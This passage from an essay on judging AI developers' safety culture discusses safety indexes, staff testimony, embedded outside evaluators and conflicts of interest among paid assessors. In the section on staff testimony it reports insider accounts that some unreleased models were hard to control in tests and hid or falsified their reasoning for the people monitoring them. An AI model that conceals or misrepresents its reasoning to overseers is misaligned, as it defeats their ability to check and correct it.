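Without that access, most raters work from published material. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on evidence from public sources and a questionnaire. Its December 2025 index covered eight developers and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or slightly lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The index's governance and accountability section is the closest to culture. In the summer 2025 edition,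 it covered the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and how the company had treated people who spoke up.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them above "weak". The low scores for risk culture described earlier come from SaferAI's later study of safety frameworks.

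SaferAI mostly grades documents. The institute's index also grades some conduct, but raters learn about conduct mainly when something goes wrong in public, so a company that successfully silences its staff may get a cleaner record than one whose staff talk to journalists. Both sets of scores also predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the dismissals that October.

In a newer rating, Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. According to a digest by the design firm ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The digest also reports a lawyer's warning that a company that publishes a very specific promise and breaks it may face a claim for deceptive marketing. A developer with a good plan could therefore score badly because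 its lawyers advised against publishing the details.

The sacrifices a company makes for safety are better evidence of its culture than its plans are. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which slowed Astra in August, with Anthropic, which held that month that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. OpenAI took the visible step even though Anthropic had the reputation for caution. This is a reason not to judge either company by reputation, though it does not show which has the better safety culture, since they had different models and OpenAI had just had the worse accident.

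Outsiders can occasionally watch a company respond to criticism. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix listed the differences between the versions. Readers can see from this which objections the company accepted, and that is close to the record of changed decisions that an inside assessor would want.

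### How much weight to give staff testimony

Employees know things about a company's safety culture that its documents leave out, and in 2026 many of them spoke out. In February, several people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within days of one another, some with public warnings. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. David Robinson left OpenAI in October, arguing that the company learns by trial and error.

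On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been hard or even impossible to control in tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

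Neither company denied it. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of one model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which the attack on Hugging Face had already shown.

The report is strong evidence that the debate exists and goes beyond a few people who have already left, but weak evidence of how many employees share the fear. Suppose the two companies have 6,000 staff between them. A reporter would have 300 possible sources if 5% of staff were afraid and 3,600 if 60% were, and she could find 25 in either case. The word "many" could describe either number, and only a survey with a high response rate could distinguish the two cases.

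What staff say publicly can overstate or understate how worried they are as a group. Worried employees are more likely than others to answer a journalist's message or to resign with an open letter. Even loyal staff have a reason to repeat the claim that a model is too powerful to release, because it makes the company look capable. But some worried employees keep quiet because they could be dismissed for talking, or because they own shares and would lose money if a launch failed.

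Resignations often have mixed motives as well. The Anthropic researcher who left in February did so partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Some turnover is also normal. At a company with 150 safety staff and 10% annual turnover, about 15 of them will leave in an ordinary year, so three angry resignation letters do not show that the rate has risen. If the company published the turnover rate for its safety teams next to the rate for similar research teams, outsiders would learn more than they could from any single letter.

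Staff testimony is better evidence about a safety culture when someone can check it. Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned that tests lacked proper monitoring, and they turned out to be right. A forecast that AI will escape human control may be just as sincere, but it is an opinion about the technology, and staff could hold it even at a company with an excellent safety culture.

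The AI developers differ from Boeing, whose leaders were more confident than its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher named Marks said of the AI companies that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment as saying that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. When staff call their executives out of touch, they may mean that these leaders express concern about risk but continue as before. To detect that gap, an assessor would need to compare what managers say about risk with what they fund and delay, not only with what staff say.

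Open dissent is consistent with a sick culture or a healthy one. Edmondson's better-led hospital units reported more errors because staff felt safe doing so, and a developer where nobody ever objects in public may just have a frightened workforce. But people also go to the press when nobody inside will listen. Three questions help to tell these apart:

- Did the person raise the concern inside first, and did anyone give a reasoned answer?
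- Does the same complaint keep coming from new people?
- Do those who spoke up still have their jobs and their projects a year later?

The public evidence about OpenAI on the first and third questions is mostly unfavourable. It includes the unheeded warnings before the attack and the October dismissals, although OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers objected is evidence in OpenAI's favour. Anthropic's critics have left less of a public record, so outsiders know less about how the company responds to them.

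### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a better source of evidence than leaks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving a METR team such access. Six METR staff received equipment and desks in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

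The right to redact mattered a great deal in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The four developers in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had removed almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

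The assessment still told outsiders something they could not have learned from Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's policy treats doubling the pace of AI progress as one mark of a highly capable model. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

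OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week arrangement in which Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

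| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, with company equipment and desks | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Agreed topics, such as one large training run for METR and tests of alignment for Transluce |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive findings; METR can say where this affected its conclusions | OpenAI can remove confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
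| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's limits on the assessors' access drew criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to give them deeper access over time.

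Another rule limits what an assessor can report about culture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an engineer's statement that her manager cut a test short, the kind of testimony the Boeing panel relied on, unless there is other evidence. Apollo may still disclose that the company declined to confirm something.

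The ban on publishing results about internal models is the more serious gap, because those are the models that worried the people who spoke to Mills. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see them, but the public will not.

SE Gyges, a writer on AI, rejects even Anthropic's stronger arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges points out that METR has few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR itself disclosed), and that Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, and Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's access. But "no meaningful check" is too strong, because METR has published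 findings that embarrassed both companies and can inform people who do have power over Anthropic.

These assessments mostly examine models, training and monitoring, and none is a review of culture, but they will still produce some evidence about culture. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If several assessors did the same every year, outsiders could compare how often each company refuses a request and whether refusals rise when the findings are bad.

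### Paying the assessor, and other anti-patterns

Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator should not depend financially on the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged this conflict and said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce avoided the conflict at OpenAI by refusing payment, though a small nonprofit cannot do that indefinitely. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

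A large experiment supports pooled funding. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Safety at an AI developer is harder to measure than pollution, so a friendly assessor could probably overstate it more easily.

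An accurate safety survey can still fail to prevent an accident. In March 2010, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had consultants survey its crew. The consultants rated the rig as fairly strong on safety management, but 46% of the crew surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig exploded five weeks later, killing 11 people. Although that was too little time to change the culture, a manager could have asked the crew what they were afraid to report.

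| Anti-pattern | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Managing to the score | Managers' bonuses depend on the survey, they remind staff of this before it opens, and scores rise while reports of near misses fall | Keep survey results out of pay, and check them against decisions that an objection changed |
| Surveying without acting | The same complaint comes top two years running, and staff hear the results months later or never | Within a month, publish the worst result with one change, its owner and its date, and ask about that change in the next survey |
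| Choosing a friendly assessor | The company picks, pays and can dismiss the assessor, who hopes for more work and has never published a finding it disliked | Let a regulator or a shared fund choose and pay, fix the term in advance, and publish every refused request |
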